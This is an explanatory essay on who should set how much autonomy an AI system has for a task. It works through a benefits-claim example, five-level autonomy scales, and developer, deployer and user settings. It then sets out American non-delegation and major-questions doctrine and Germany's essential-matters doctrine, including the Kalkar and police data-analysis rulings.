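# Who should decide how much autonomy an AI system gets for a task

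## What an AI system's autonomy level is and who can set it

An AI system's autonomy level is how far the system may act on a task without a human deciding, approving or watching. A spam filter deletes messages with nobody watching. A program that suggests wording to a judge changes nothing until the judge accepts a suggestion. Most of what companies now sell as AI agents falls between the two. These agents are AI systems with tools that let them take actions such as running code, sending messages or moving money.

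Someone has to make the autonomy decision, which is the choice of autonomy level for each task. It can be the developer, who builds the system and puts it on the market, or the deployer, the ministry, army or hospital that uses the system in its own work. It can also be a legislature or a regulator, an executive body that makes or applies rules under statutory powers. Often several of them make the decision for the same task, and their choices do not always agree.

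Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Much recent writing on agents uses a five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names each level after the role left to the user. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which a designer intends an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguishes it from agency, which is roughly what the agent has the means to do.

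### Five levels and one claim

Suppose the law grants a heating subsidy to households below an income limit, and a hardship clause lets officials pay a household slightly above it. The clause gives officials discretion, meaning a choice between lawful outcomes. A family applies after a one-off redundancy payment pushed its income over the limit. The user is the benefits official who uses the system on the family's file. The family is what *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the recipient, the person who is subject to the system's action but had no part in producing it.

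1. Operator. The official runs the case, and the system does what she asks when she asks it: it fetches the tax record, it adds up the pay slips. She reads the hardship clause, decides, and writes the letter.
2. Collaborator. Official and system plan the work together and split it. The system takes the arithmetic and the heating bills, she keeps the hardship question, and she can edit its work or take over any step at any time.
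3. Consultant. The system plans and does most of the work and comes to her for what it lacks. Does this office usually count redundancy pay as income? She answers, and she can send a draft back with comments, but she may have no means of taking over the file herself.
4. Approver. The system works the claim through to a finished refusal and puts it in front of her to sign. Otherwise it contacts her only when it is stuck, say for want of a password to the tax database.
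5. Observer. The system refuses the claim and sends the letter. She can read the log, and she can shut the whole system down, but she has no way to step into this one case.

At the top level, the refusal is a fully automated decision, meaning that it has legal effect and no human reviews it before it goes out. Many data protection laws treat such decisions separately. The approver level, level four, can also include them, because Feng and colleagues let the user specify beforehand which actions need approval. Those conditions therefore matter as much as the level number. One office might require a signature on every refusal, and another only on refusals worth more than €500. In the second office, most families would get a fully automated decision even though the system is formally at level four.

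A "user" in this scale can also be a second AI system, so an agent could rank as level three while consulting only another program. To the family, that is the same as having no human involved, so only human involvement counts towards the autonomy level as defined above.

The level also depends on the task, so one product can have several levels. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, and most covered a range. ChatGPT answered questions at level one and acted on websites at level four, through the same chat window. The index warns that people may not know in advance which of their requests will lead to real actions.

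### Autonomy is not capability

Feng and colleagues reject a tight link between an agent's autonomy and its capability, so the five levels are not stages of technical progress. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, and a fairly limited one can work alone on a simple, well-bounded job. Some other scales do link the two. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, describes one by Morris and colleagues in which autonomy increases with capability.

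ExxonMobil grades each of its AI agents twice, once for what it can do and once for what it may do, as Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They report two systems that the company deliberately holds one level below their ability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this unsupervised, but a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data downstream, so a person approves the consequential steps. The other helps engineers work through about 20,000 field reports a year. It only advises, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. Zheng and colleagues compare this to office life, where a person may be able to do something and still need a signature first.

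They also set a maximum autonomy for each level of capability. This seems to conflict with their remark that a less capable system may get more freedom within a narrow scope, but the two are consistent if capability means capability at the task in hand. An old script that compares an income with a limit can safely grant the easy claims by itself, though it is not intelligent in any interesting sense and would be hopeless at applying the hardship clause.

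Autonomy is harder to separate from capability once somebody tries to measure it. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on test tasks, first without help and then with increasing human involvement, and assigning its level by the round in which it passes. An agent that passes without help is level five. But this test measures how much help the agent needs, which looks like capability, and doesn't show whether anyone has required it to consult a person.

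Usage data gives some evidence that an AI system's autonomy and its capability move separately. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it stopped. The median stretch was about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Anthropic infers that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Running time is a crude proxy for autonomy, as the company admits, since a better model may finish the same job sooner. Still, if capability alone drove the trend, one would expect running times to jump when new models came out, and they didn't.

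### Three questions about one refusal

A family that gets a refusal from a machine may have any of three complaints, and public argument tends to run them together.

When an AI system refuses a benefit claim, the claimant may object in three ways. They may think the outcome is wrong, because redundancy pay shouldn't count or the hardship clause should have saved the claim. They may think the system decided too much and an official should have read the file. Or they may challenge the authority of whoever decided that no official needed to, which could be the software company, the head of the benefits office, the minister or parliament. An appeal on the merits addresses the first objection and a human review addresses the second, but neither addresses the third.

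Whether a decision is good and whether it was properly authorised are separate questions. A system can correctly refuse a subsidy claim even though nobody with the power to do so authorised it to refuse claims, and a parliament can follow the constitution in authorising full automation and still make a bad choice. Agreement about the subsidy and the best level of autonomy therefore doesn't settle who should have the power to choose that level.

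Frameworks for autonomy levels tend to assume an answer to the question of who should decide. Feng and colleagues write for developers and call autonomy a design decision that developers make, though they add that an outside body might certify an agent's maximum level. For Zheng and colleagues, the limit depends on how much accountability the deploying organisation is prepared to accept. Letting that organisation decide is fairly acceptable when an oil company is choosing for its own data platform, but much less so when a benefits office is choosing for people who cannot take their claim elsewhere.

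Even inside the deploying organisation, the person using an AI system may have had no say in its autonomy level. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The bank staff among them had to explain loan decisions to customers even though underwriting software had made them. Lee and colleagues call this an asymmetry of accountability and authority, because the worker still answers for an outcome that she no longer decides. Sixteen interviews can't show how common this arrangement is, but they do show that the user and whoever chose the autonomy level can be different people.

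### Where people set the level

For the heating subsidy there are at least six places where somebody can fix how much the system does alone.

The developer is the first to set an AI system's autonomy level, through training and product design. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, requires the assistant to stay within a "scope of autonomy" that it shares with the user. The scope covers which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend or change along the way, and when it must stop and ask. A product can set the scope, for example through a coding tool's switch for applying changes automatically, or the assistant can propose one for a single job, with a budget and a deadline. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor businesses building on the company's models can override,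 from defaults, which they can. The duty to keep to an agreed scope is a hard rule, but the customer largely decides what the scope includes.

The deployer then sets the system's permissions. The benefits office decides whether the system may write to the payment database or only read it, and whether refusals need a signature. The individual official may then have her own settings. Claude Code, for instance, asks by default for manual approval of each action, but its users can switch to approving everything automatically. Anthropic found that new users did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did it in more than 40%.

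The other three places belong to the state. A regulator may have to approve a system before anyone uses it, and can attach conditions to the approval. Reed and colleagues give the example of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which sets up certification for self-driving vehicles and their operators, including something close to a driving test for the vehicle. A ministry may issue binding general rules under a statute, known as secondary legislation. The statute itself may also fix the level, for example by requiring an official to decide every hardship case. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on designing agents for regulated work, treats the EU's data protection regulation and its AI Act as hard limits of this sort, because they reserve certain decisions for people.

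The statute is formally at the top of this hierarchy, but it may not work that way in practice. Suppose parliament requires an official to approve every refusal, and the system then sends her 300 finished refusals a day. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, she has 96 seconds for each. If she signs them all unread, the system is still level four under the law but is level five in practice for the families. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping among the open problems of the approver level. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk of it wherever a human formally has the last word, and leave the regulated organisation to counter it through training and procedure. Requiring more approvals may not help, since OpenAI warns that constant requests to confirm trivial actions can teach people to confirm everything.

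Product settings can undo a safeguard less visibly. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents. It requires human approval by default, but agents that start automatically, for example when a record changes, can run in the background without it. A manager who had read only about the default would wrongly assume that someone approves what these agents do. A product can also lack a safeguard that the deployer needs. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent in the same index, gave users no real way to intervene between the request and the result. A deployer whose rules required consultation partway through a task would have had to buy a different product, because no setting allowed it.

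Anthropic interprets its own figures more optimistically. The experienced users who approved everything automatically also interrupted the agent more often than newcomers did, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible for programmers, who see the code change and can usually change it back. It applies poorly to a refusal letter, which the family may have opened before anyone at the office notices a mistake. A legal power to set the autonomy level is therefore of little use to a parliament or regulator that cannot find out how deployers have configured their systems and what the approvers do.

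### Statutes, secondary legislation and two doctrines

A statute is a law passed by the legislature, normally after public debate in which the opposition can propose amendments and the members vote on the record. Secondary legislation is just as binding, but a minister or an agency writes it, faster and with less scrutiny, and it is valid only within the limits of the statute that permits it. In Britain, Parliament can usually accept or reject such rules but not amend them. Both kinds of law can govern the same autonomy decision. Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it, and a minister can specify by regulations which cases do or do not have such involvement. A minister could therefore change whether the official with her 96 seconds counts as meaningfully involved, without a new Act.

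Constitutions limit who can make rules because voters can remove legislators, members of parliament must debate their opponents in public, and an executive that writes the rules it applies faces little restraint. But legislatures are slow and know little about software. Every modern state therefore lets its executive make many rules, and the dispute is over how many and on what terms. United States courts apply the non-delegation doctrine, under which a legislature may not hand its lawmaking power to others without sufficient guidance. German courts use the essential-matters doctrine, or *Wesentlichkeitstheorie*, under which parliament must itself decide what is essential, above all for fundamental rights.

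## The American non-delegation doctrine and laws that let an agency set AI autonomy

Article I of the US Constitution gives Congress all the legislative powers that the Constitution grants. American judges infer that Congress may not pass those powers to anyone else, though no clause explicitly forbids it. *Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2025), an article in the Cato Institute's yearly review of Supreme Court cases, traces the idea to John Locke. On this view, the people gave Congress their lawmaking power, so Congress needs their consent before giving it to anyone else. This makes the doctrine a ban on sub-delegation, which occurs when a body passes on a power that the law gave it.

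Courts allow Congress to settle a policy and leave an agency to work out the details. The agency is then executing the law, even if it uses a good deal of judgement and its rules bind everyone. Congress goes too far when it leaves the policy itself to the agency. Suppose Congress orders a benefits agency to let AI systems decide claims alone wherever they make fewer mistakes than officials. Congress has chosen the policy, and the agency has to measure error rates. If Congress instead tells the agency to do as it thinks best about AI, it has left the policy to the agency. Most real statutes fall between these two examples, and Justice Antonin Scalia once described the dispute over delegation as one of degree rather than principle.

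The Supreme Court adopted its non-delegation test in 1928, in *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States*. Congress had told the President to adjust customs duties to even out production costs at home and abroad. The Court unanimously upheld the law because it gave the President an "intelligible principle" to follow. Judges now apply the version of the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). They look for the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its power, and they ask whether courts and the public could tell if the agency had disobeyed. The more power Congress grants, the more guidance it must supply. Congress can let an agency define "country grain elevators" with very little guidance, but it must give more for a rule that affects the whole national economy.

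### Two defeats in 1935 and none since

The Court has used this test to strike down acts of Congress twice, both in 1935 and both involving parts of the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law. The provision in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* let the President ban the transport of certain petroleum products but gave no criterion for whether or when he should. The provision in *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* let him regulate almost any business in the country in almost any way by approving "codes of fair competition", guided only by general aims such as expanding the economy.

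Since then the Court has upheld powers to regulate in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" rates and air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". Out of context, these phrases are hardly more precise than the aims in *Schechter*, but the Court reasons that each Act's purpose and other requirements show what its phrase means.

In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the stricter view came close to winning. Congress had created a sex offender register and left it to the attorney general to apply the scheme to people convicted earlier. The Court upheld this 5–3 (SCOTUSblog, *Gundy v. United States*), but Justice Elena Kagan's opinion had only four votes. She read the statute narrowly, as requiring the attorney general to apply the scheme to earlier offenders as soon as feasible, with no choice about whether to do so. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, with Chief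 Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas. Gorsuch wanted Congress to decide the policy and leave the executive to find facts or fill in details. Justice Samuel Alito agreed only with the result and said he was willing to reconsider the test. Without his vote, according to SCOTUSblog, the Court would have split 4–4. Justice Brett Kavanaugh had joined the Court too late to take part, so lawyers reasonably expected that the next case might revive the doctrine.

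That case, *Consumers' Research*, concerned a federal law that makes telephone carriers pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the payment. Gorsuch pointed out that the rate had risen from under 4% of the relevant revenue in 1998 to nearly 37% in 2025 without any change to the statute, partly because that revenue had shrunk. The challengers argued that Congress must at least fix a rate or a cap, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument 6–3.

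Kagan, writing for the majority this time, went through the limits in the statute. The FCC may collect only what is "sufficient" for the subsidies, which she read as both a minimum and a maximum. The subsidized services must also be essential to education, health or safety, already widely used, and affordable. She added that a numerical cap would prove little by itself, because a law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would have a cap but give the agency no guidance.

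Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, saw a list of factors that the FCC could balance as it liked. But he applied the ordinary test, since the challengers had said they could win without a stricter one. So the Court has not squarely rejected his *Gundy* position, although Roberts, who had supported it, now voted with Kagan. A *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, also called *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), describes the doctrine as "remarkably lax". According to an article on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, the doctrine has more room to develop, because all three main opinions stressed that context matters and that Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. Lower courts could build on both points, and an AI case would give them a chance to do so, since a power to set autonomy levels might cover one piece of government software or most of the economy.

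### The major questions doctrine and the tariff case

A court can also reject an agency's rule while leaving the statute behind it in place. Under the major questions doctrine, judges presume that Congress reserves decisions of vast economic and political significance for itself, so an agency claiming the power to make one must show that Congress clearly authorised it. If the agency can't, Congress can still grant the power in clearer words. Kavanaugh, concurring in *Consumers' Research*, gave this doctrine as one reason that broad delegations now worry him less.

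In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" did not include forcing the country away from coal. The Court had already stopped the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) from imposing a vaccine mandate on 84 million Americans. In 2023 it held that a power to "waive or modify" student-loan rules did not include cancelling $430 billion of debt.

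President Trump imposed tariffs on goods from every trading partner under a 1977 emergency law that lets a president "regulate" importation. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the law does not authorise tariffs.

All six justices in the majority agreed on the main reading of the text. When Congress gives a president power over tariffs, it mentions duties expressly and attaches limits, and the government could not name one statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. But only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the parts of Roberts's opinion that rested on the major questions doctrine, so those parts had three votes and the Court decided the case without the doctrine.

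Kagan, with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because ordinary interpretation gave the same answer. The provision's nine verbs and eleven objects combine into 99 powers. Leaving aside "regulate importation", none of them raises revenue, so it would be strange if that one did.

Gorsuch replied that Kagan was using the doctrine under another name. He said she had read equally broad wording generously in the vaccine, coal and student-loan cases, but was now relying on how large and how new the claimed power was, as judges do under the doctrine. He defended it as an old rule of agency law, under which an agent needs express authority for extraordinary acts. He also thought it protects Congress, because if a court wrongly reads a doubtful statute in the President's favour, Congress needs a new law to take the power back, and the President can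 veto it. Kagan answered that she had read each statute in its own context, as she always did, and that the contexts were different.

In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, published in The Regulatory Review, law professor Ronald Levin sides with Kagan on the charge of inconsistency. He concludes that the major questions doctrine now looks weaker, partly because Barrett treats it as ordinary reading in context and refuses to require special clarity from Congress. That conclusion may be too strong for domestic rules. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented in the tariff case, but all three had previously accepted the doctrine's use against agencies, and Kavanaugh set it aside mainly because tariffs concern foreign affairs. Along with Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, they make up six justices who have applied the doctrine in some form to domestic regulation, which would include a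 rule on AI in American benefits offices.

### Three invented laws

Suppose Congress creates an AI Office and gives it one instruction: "The Office shall by regulation set appropriate autonomy levels for AI systems." This power covers everything from spam filters to mortgage approvals, in government and in private firms. The Court's sliding scale requires more guidance for broader powers, so this one needs substantial guidance, and the word "appropriate" gives almost none. A cautious Office could require a human signature on every action of every system, and a later one could drop that requirement entirely to make services cheaper. No judge could hold that either had disobeyed Congress.

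The Office's lawyers would point out that the Court has upheld "public interest" as a standard, and could add that one of the banking laws Kagan cited lets a regulator charge what it considers "necessary or appropriate" for its work. But the surrounding statutes gave those phrases content, so a judge would look for similar context here. If the Act began by stating that its purpose was to prevent injury from AI systems, the Court would probably read "appropriate" as "appropriate for preventing injury" and uphold the law, much as Kagan did with the statute in *Gundy*. If the sentence stood alone, it would be uncomfortably similar to the provision struck down in *Panama Refining*. The Court has struck down no statute under this test for some 90 years, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation article, but a sentence that covered the whole economy without a stated purpose would give it a good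 reason to do so again.

Now suppose Congress writes a narrower law, for AI systems that decide claims for federal benefits. The Office must set an autonomy level for each kind of claim. It may let a system decide alone only if tests show that the system errs no more often than officials do, and only if the agency can undo a mistake within 30 days. Whatever the tests show, no system may refuse a claim without an official's approval. On the five-level scale from Feng and colleagues, this limits refusals to level four, the approver level. A system could still grant the easy heating subsidies by itself.

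This law would almost certainly survive a non-delegation challenge. Congress has chosen a policy of accuracy and the chance to repair mistakes, and has fixed a limit. A claimant's lawyer could check the Office's work by asking for the error rates. The Supreme Court accepted looser criteria for the telephone fund. Even Gorsuch might have little to object to, since the Office would mostly be finding facts.

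This law survives a non-delegation challenge more because of its criteria than because of its ceiling. A ceiling with no criteria would have the same flaw as the $5 trillion cap, and a ceiling of level five would rule out nothing. The wording of the criteria also matters. In *Consumers' Research*, the majority held that the FCC must satisfy each of the main conditions, while Gorsuch believed it could trade them off against one another. If Congress had merely told the Office to "consider" accuracy, reversibility, cost and innovation, his complaint would be much stronger, although the majority would probably still uphold the law. The non-delegation doctrine does not test whether the ceiling is effective in practice, and an official with 96 seconds for each file can satisfy the statute without reading anything.

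In the last example, Congress has passed no AI law. OSHA relies on its existing duty to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" and orders every employer to keep AI agents at the approver level or below. Employers who sue have little reason to challenge the statute itself. They would argue that OSHA has exceeded it, and they could draw most of their arguments from the vaccine case. The order would impose large costs on offices in every industry, and OSHA has no history of deciding who must approve a loan or an email. The statutory language also concerns the safety of workers, whereas most of the harm from a badly supervised agent would fall on customers and claimants.

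The order would probably fail. The six justices who have applied the major questions doctrine to agencies could ask for clear authorisation and find none. Kagan dissented in the vaccine case, but she might reach the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute, because a wrongly refused loan injures nobody at work. A narrower OSHA rule requiring a person to watch any AI-controlled vehicle that moves among warehouse staff would be much more likely to survive. It would address a physical danger to workers, which OSHA usually regulates. The statute's age would matter little, because Congress wrote it in general terms so that it could cover new machines.

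### Stricter courts in the states

State agencies run most American benefit programmes day to day, and many state courts, applying their own constitutions, enforce non-delegation more strictly than the federal courts do. In 2020 the Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor issue "reasonable" orders that he or she considered "necessary" to protect life and property in an emergency. The court found that "reasonable" and "necessary" gave too little guidance for a power that had no time limit and covered nearly every part of life. The law on "appropriate" autonomy would be at serious risk of being struck down in Michigan even if it included a statement of purpose.

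Florida's Supreme Court went further in *Askew v. Cross Key Waterways* (1978), which concerned a law that let a state commission choose areas for special building controls. The legislature had supplied criteria, including an area's environmental and historical importance, but had set no priorities among the places and resources competing for protection. The court held that this left the basic policy choice to the commission. A Florida copy of the benefits law should be upheld, because both of its conditions are compulsory and the Office never has to rank them. A version that only listed things to consider might well be struck down in Florida even if federal courts would uphold it.

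### Objections to the two doctrines

The obvious objection to the non-delegation doctrine is that it hardly ever decides a federal case. In *Article I, Section 1*, a commentary for the National Constitution Center, Yale law professor William Eskridge and federal appeals judge Neomi Rao disagree about what to conclude from this. Eskridge thinks that in practice the Constitution contains a *delegation* doctrine, under which Congress may delegate and courts keep agencies within the limits Congress set. Rao thinks the courts have failed to enforce an essential rule, in part because the line between making law and executing it is often hard to draw. Without enforcement, members of Congress can leave difficult choices to agencies and escape the blame.

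Supporters of the doctrine can reply that it affects how judges read statutes even when they strike nothing down. In *Gundy*, Kagan accepted that an unlimited power would raise a constitutional question, and she read the statute as giving the attorney general a limited one. She likewise read "sufficient" as setting a maximum for the FCC. Somebody who challenged the "appropriate" law could therefore lose and still leave the AI Office with much less freedom than the law's wording suggests. This answers the charge that the doctrine does nothing, but it is less satisfying to anyone who wants Congress to choose the policy, because a judge would have chosen much of it.

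The history is also disputed. Eskridge thinks the opening words of Article I are ambiguous and could bar Congress from delegating any power to make binding rules, bar it only from letting others pass statutes, or make Congress supreme and free to delegate. Early Congresses did make broad grants of power. Kavanaugh's concurrence lists a 1790 law that let officials grant patents for any invention they found "sufficiently useful and important", and a 1794 law that let the President impose embargoes when he thought public safety required it.

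In the tariff case, Gorsuch cited early examples of resistance to delegation. He recalled that the House of Representatives in the Second Congress refused to let the President choose postal routes. When members of the Fifth Congress objected to letting the President raise an army of up to 10,000 men, nobody answered that Congress could delegate whatever it liked, although the bill passed. The record as a whole suggests that early politicians believed in a limit but tolerated a lot of discretion within it. That makes it hard to call the whole doctrine a modern invention or to derive a strict version of it from the founding era. The record also gives little help in deciding whether a law on AI autonomy would exceed the limit.

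Critics of the major questions doctrine ask what counts as "major". The Court has never set a threshold, and has applied the label to a programme worth nearly $50 billion, to $430 billion of student debt and to tariffs that the government said were worth trillions. Eskridge adds that even clear statutory language may not satisfy the Court. OSHA's statute allowed emergency standards against "grave danger" from toxic or harmful agents, and he thinks the virus behind Covid-19 was plainly such a danger. He also accuses the Court's Republican majority of using the doctrine more readily against President Biden than against President Trump. The tariff ruling only partly undercuts that charge, because three members of that majority invoked the doctrine against Trump and the other three voted to uphold his tariffs.

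Barrett replies that nobody needs a threshold. An ordinary reader expects clearer words for a larger grant of power, so the size of the power an agency claims is one clue to what Congress meant. Gorsuch cites an English judge who in 1765 wanted the state's authority to be "as clear as it is extensive". This sliding scale is a sensible enough way to read a text, but it doesn't help a regulator much beforehand. A lawyer at OSHA could be fairly sure that an order covering every AI agent in the country is major and that a rule for warehouse vehicles is not, but would have to guess about a rule on software that sets workers' shifts.

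### Private firms and their own products

When a software company sells an agent with automatic approval switched on, it makes an autonomy decision that may affect more people than any regulation. Neither doctrine applies to that decision, because Article I limits what Congress may do with legislative power and the company isn't exercising any. A company may choose how its own product works unless a law forbids the choice. A family whose subsidy claim the software refuses can ask what authority the benefits office had to rely on it, but has no Article I complaint against the developer. That changes if a statute makes one firm's choices binding on others. Congress passed such a statute when it let some coal producers set rules for their whole industry, and the Supreme Court rejected the scheme in 1936 under a separate rule on private delegation.

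So these doctrines limit regulators but not the firms that develop and deploy AI systems. If a court struck down the "appropriate" law or blocked OSHA's order, Congress could still decide the matter itself. Until it did, those firms would keep setting the systems' autonomy levels, subject to any other laws that applied.

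## The German and European rule that parliament must decide essential matters

Under Germany's essential-matters doctrine, the more severely a measure restricts someone's fundamental rights, the more of it parliament must settle itself. German judges therefore look mainly at the people affected when deciding what parliament had to settle, whereas American judges ask whether Congress gave an agency enough guidance.

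A court applies the doctrine in two steps. It first asks whether the state needs a statute before it may act. If so, it asks how much the statute itself must settle and how much it may leave to a ministry or an agency. Suppose a benefits office lets an automated system refuse a family's heating subsidy, and no law mentions such systems. The family's lawyer would argue that the office needed a statute. If parliament had passed a law that said only "automated systems may decide claims", the lawyer would argue that it left too much open. According to *Reichweite der Wesentlichkeitslehre* (2015), by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, the requirements in both steps become stricter as the matter becomes more important.

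### Prisoners, pupils and spelling

The German constitution, the Basic Law, doesn't expressly state a general rule that officials need authority from a statute. Lawyers derive it from democracy, the rule of law and the fundamental rights. But Article 80 expressly requires a statute that lets the executive make binding rules to specify the content, purpose and extent of that power.

For a long time, officials could restrict the rights of prisoners and pupils through internal rules, without a statute, because lawyers considered both groups to be in a special relationship of subordination to the state. The Federal Constitutional Court abandoned that idea in 1972, in a case about a prisoner's letters. Education ministers had also been reforming schools by decree, and courts later held that sex education, the choice of compulsory foreign language and the reorganisation of the upper secondary years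 all needed a decision by parliament.

In one school case, the court held that a statute could not merely name expulsion as a topic and leave all the conditions to a ministry, because expulsion can shut a pupil out of a whole type of school. But a ministry could write the rules for making a pupil repeat a year, since that is a much milder intrusion and the court thought parliament couldn't reasonably work through every situation in which it might happen.

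Besides the depth of the intrusion, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages list the number of people affected, the length and cost of the effects, and the consequences for the structure of the state as reasons for parliament to decide. Other considerations favour the executive. The facts may change quickly, the answer may depend on expertise outside the law, and members of parliament have limited time and knowledge. Considerations on both sides apply to a decision to let AI systems refuse benefits. It could affect many people for years, but the technology may change while parliament is still considering the bill.

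According to the Constitutional Court, political controversy doesn't make a matter essential, though some scholars disagree. Germans argued bitterly about a spelling reform in the 1990s, but in 1998 the court held that ministers could introduce it in schools without a special statute.

### The Kalkar reactor

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) concerned a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. The authorities had granted a first partial permit in December 1972, and a farmer who lived within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act had general licensing rules but no criteria specific to fast breeders. The higher administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia thought that parliament had to set such criteria because a plutonium industry could affect public safety and civil rights, and it referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

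The Constitutional Court agreed that only parliament could decide whether the country should have nuclear energy, because the choice widely affects citizens' freedom and living conditions. But parliament had made that choice by passing the Act, which the court considered to cover fast breeders too. Kalkar was a prototype, and parliament would not have to decide on large-scale use before the 1990s. The court also held that parliament does not have to make every important decision itself. Under the Basic Law, the government has its own democratic legitimacy, and some far-reaching political choices belong to bodies other than parliament.

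The court then had to decide whether the Act, which allowed a licence only if the applicant took every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology, was precise enough. The judges compared this wording with two other standards. If a statute refers to generally recognised technical rules, officials need only find out what most practitioners think, but practice lags behind new developments. A reference to the "state of the art" avoids this lag but makes the facts harder to establish. The Act went further than both by tying the licence to current science.

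Fixed safety limits would have been clearer, but the court thought they would make people less safe, because they would soon be out of date. It described the open wording as a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". It also let the executive, which is better placed to keep adjusting safety measures, judge how much residual risk was acceptable. But the executive had to follow the principle that the worse the possible harm, the less likely it must be.

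Even after passing the Act, parliament might have to reconsider its decision if new developments undermined it. It has since done so twice, deciding in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and in 2011 to do so faster (Federal Constitutional Court, 2016).

The Kalkar reactor never ran. According to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the project, its builders finished it in 1985 but could not get an operating licence, because the governing party in North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power. The project ended in March 1991. Parliament had taken the basic decision, as the doctrine requires, but a state government still determined what happened to the reactor. Whoever applies an open standard may therefore decide much more than technical details.

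### Police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) is much closer to a ruling on AI autonomy. In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis platform from the American company Palantir. It connected police databases that had been separate, including one with records on witnesses, people who had reported crimes and people involved in traffic accidents. Hesse's parliament passed a law authorizing the platform in 2018, and Hamburg passed a very similar law in 2019 but had not yet used it. In Hesse 2,099 people had access, and the police used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year.

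Both laws let the police use automated analysis "in justified individual cases" to avert a danger, or to prevent serious crimes before there was any identifiable danger. Only the second power was properly before the court, and it accounted for 12,000 of Hesse's 14,000 cases. On 16 February 2023 the court declared Hamburg's version void and Hesse's incompatible with the Basic Law. Hesse could keep using the power until the end of September 2023 under strict conditions, including written reasons in every case.

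The laws did not limit the data or methods the police could use. In principle, they could build a profile of almost anybody in their records with one click, and an accident witness might become a suspect because software had found a pattern. The court considered this as serious as covert surveillance. A power that broad is constitutional only where specific facts point to an identifiable danger to something as important as life, liberty or the security of the state.

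Parliament can let the police start the analysis before there is an identifiable danger if the statute limits the data and methods enough to make the analysis much less intrusive. The court's detailed instructions on dividing the work between parliament and the executive apply to this kind of statute. The court left open whether a statute that requires an identifiable danger needs the same detail.

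For early use, the statute must specify which datasets may go into the platform and how far this may happen automatically. It must exclude data from bugged homes and hacked devices. It must also expressly rule out self-learning systems and contain basic rules that limit the degree of automation. The police cannot meet these requirements by choosing a modest configuration themselves. If parliament wants to confine searches to individual search terms, or stop software from rating how dangerous a person is, the statute must provide for that too. The English translation says parliament must supply the "basic legal framework". The original German, quoted in an expert statement to the Bundestag, is *wesentlichen Grundlagen*, or essential foundations, a term from the essential-matters doctrine.

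The executive may fill in organisational and technical details that need frequent updating, either by secondary legislation or, if the statute provides a basis for them, by administrative rules. The statute must also require the authorities to write their criteria in general terms, document them reliably and publish them. The court reasoned that people rarely learn that the police have analysed their data, so they don't sue, and judges get no chance to clarify vague wording case by case. Data protection officers can check the published criteria instead.

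The judges treated the degree of automation as a factor in how serious an intrusion is. An analysis is less intrusive if the software can take only a limited number of matching steps before a person has to prompt it again. It is more intrusive when the software looks for statistical anomalies without a search term, and particularly so when it evaluates individuals. These distinctions form a rough scale of autonomy, and parliament must set the basic limits on it for early use.

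The court allowed police to use self-learning systems, but only with special procedural safeguards. It worried that these systems can create and refine their own suspect profiles until neither officers nor judges can follow the reasoning, and that they may discriminate. It added that outsiders might secretly manipulate software from private companies or foreign states. The court didn't say what the safeguards must be, because the complaints on that point were inadmissible.

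Hamburg had tried to exclude self-learning software by writing "data interpretation" instead of "data analysis", but the court saw no clear difference between the terms. The court judged the law by the most intrusive use that its wording permitted, so it did not matter that the police used the power cautiously or that the technology of the day could do less than the law allowed. By the same reasoning, a benefits office could not make a vague statute valid by promising to keep an official involved.

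### Legislation and lawsuits since 2023

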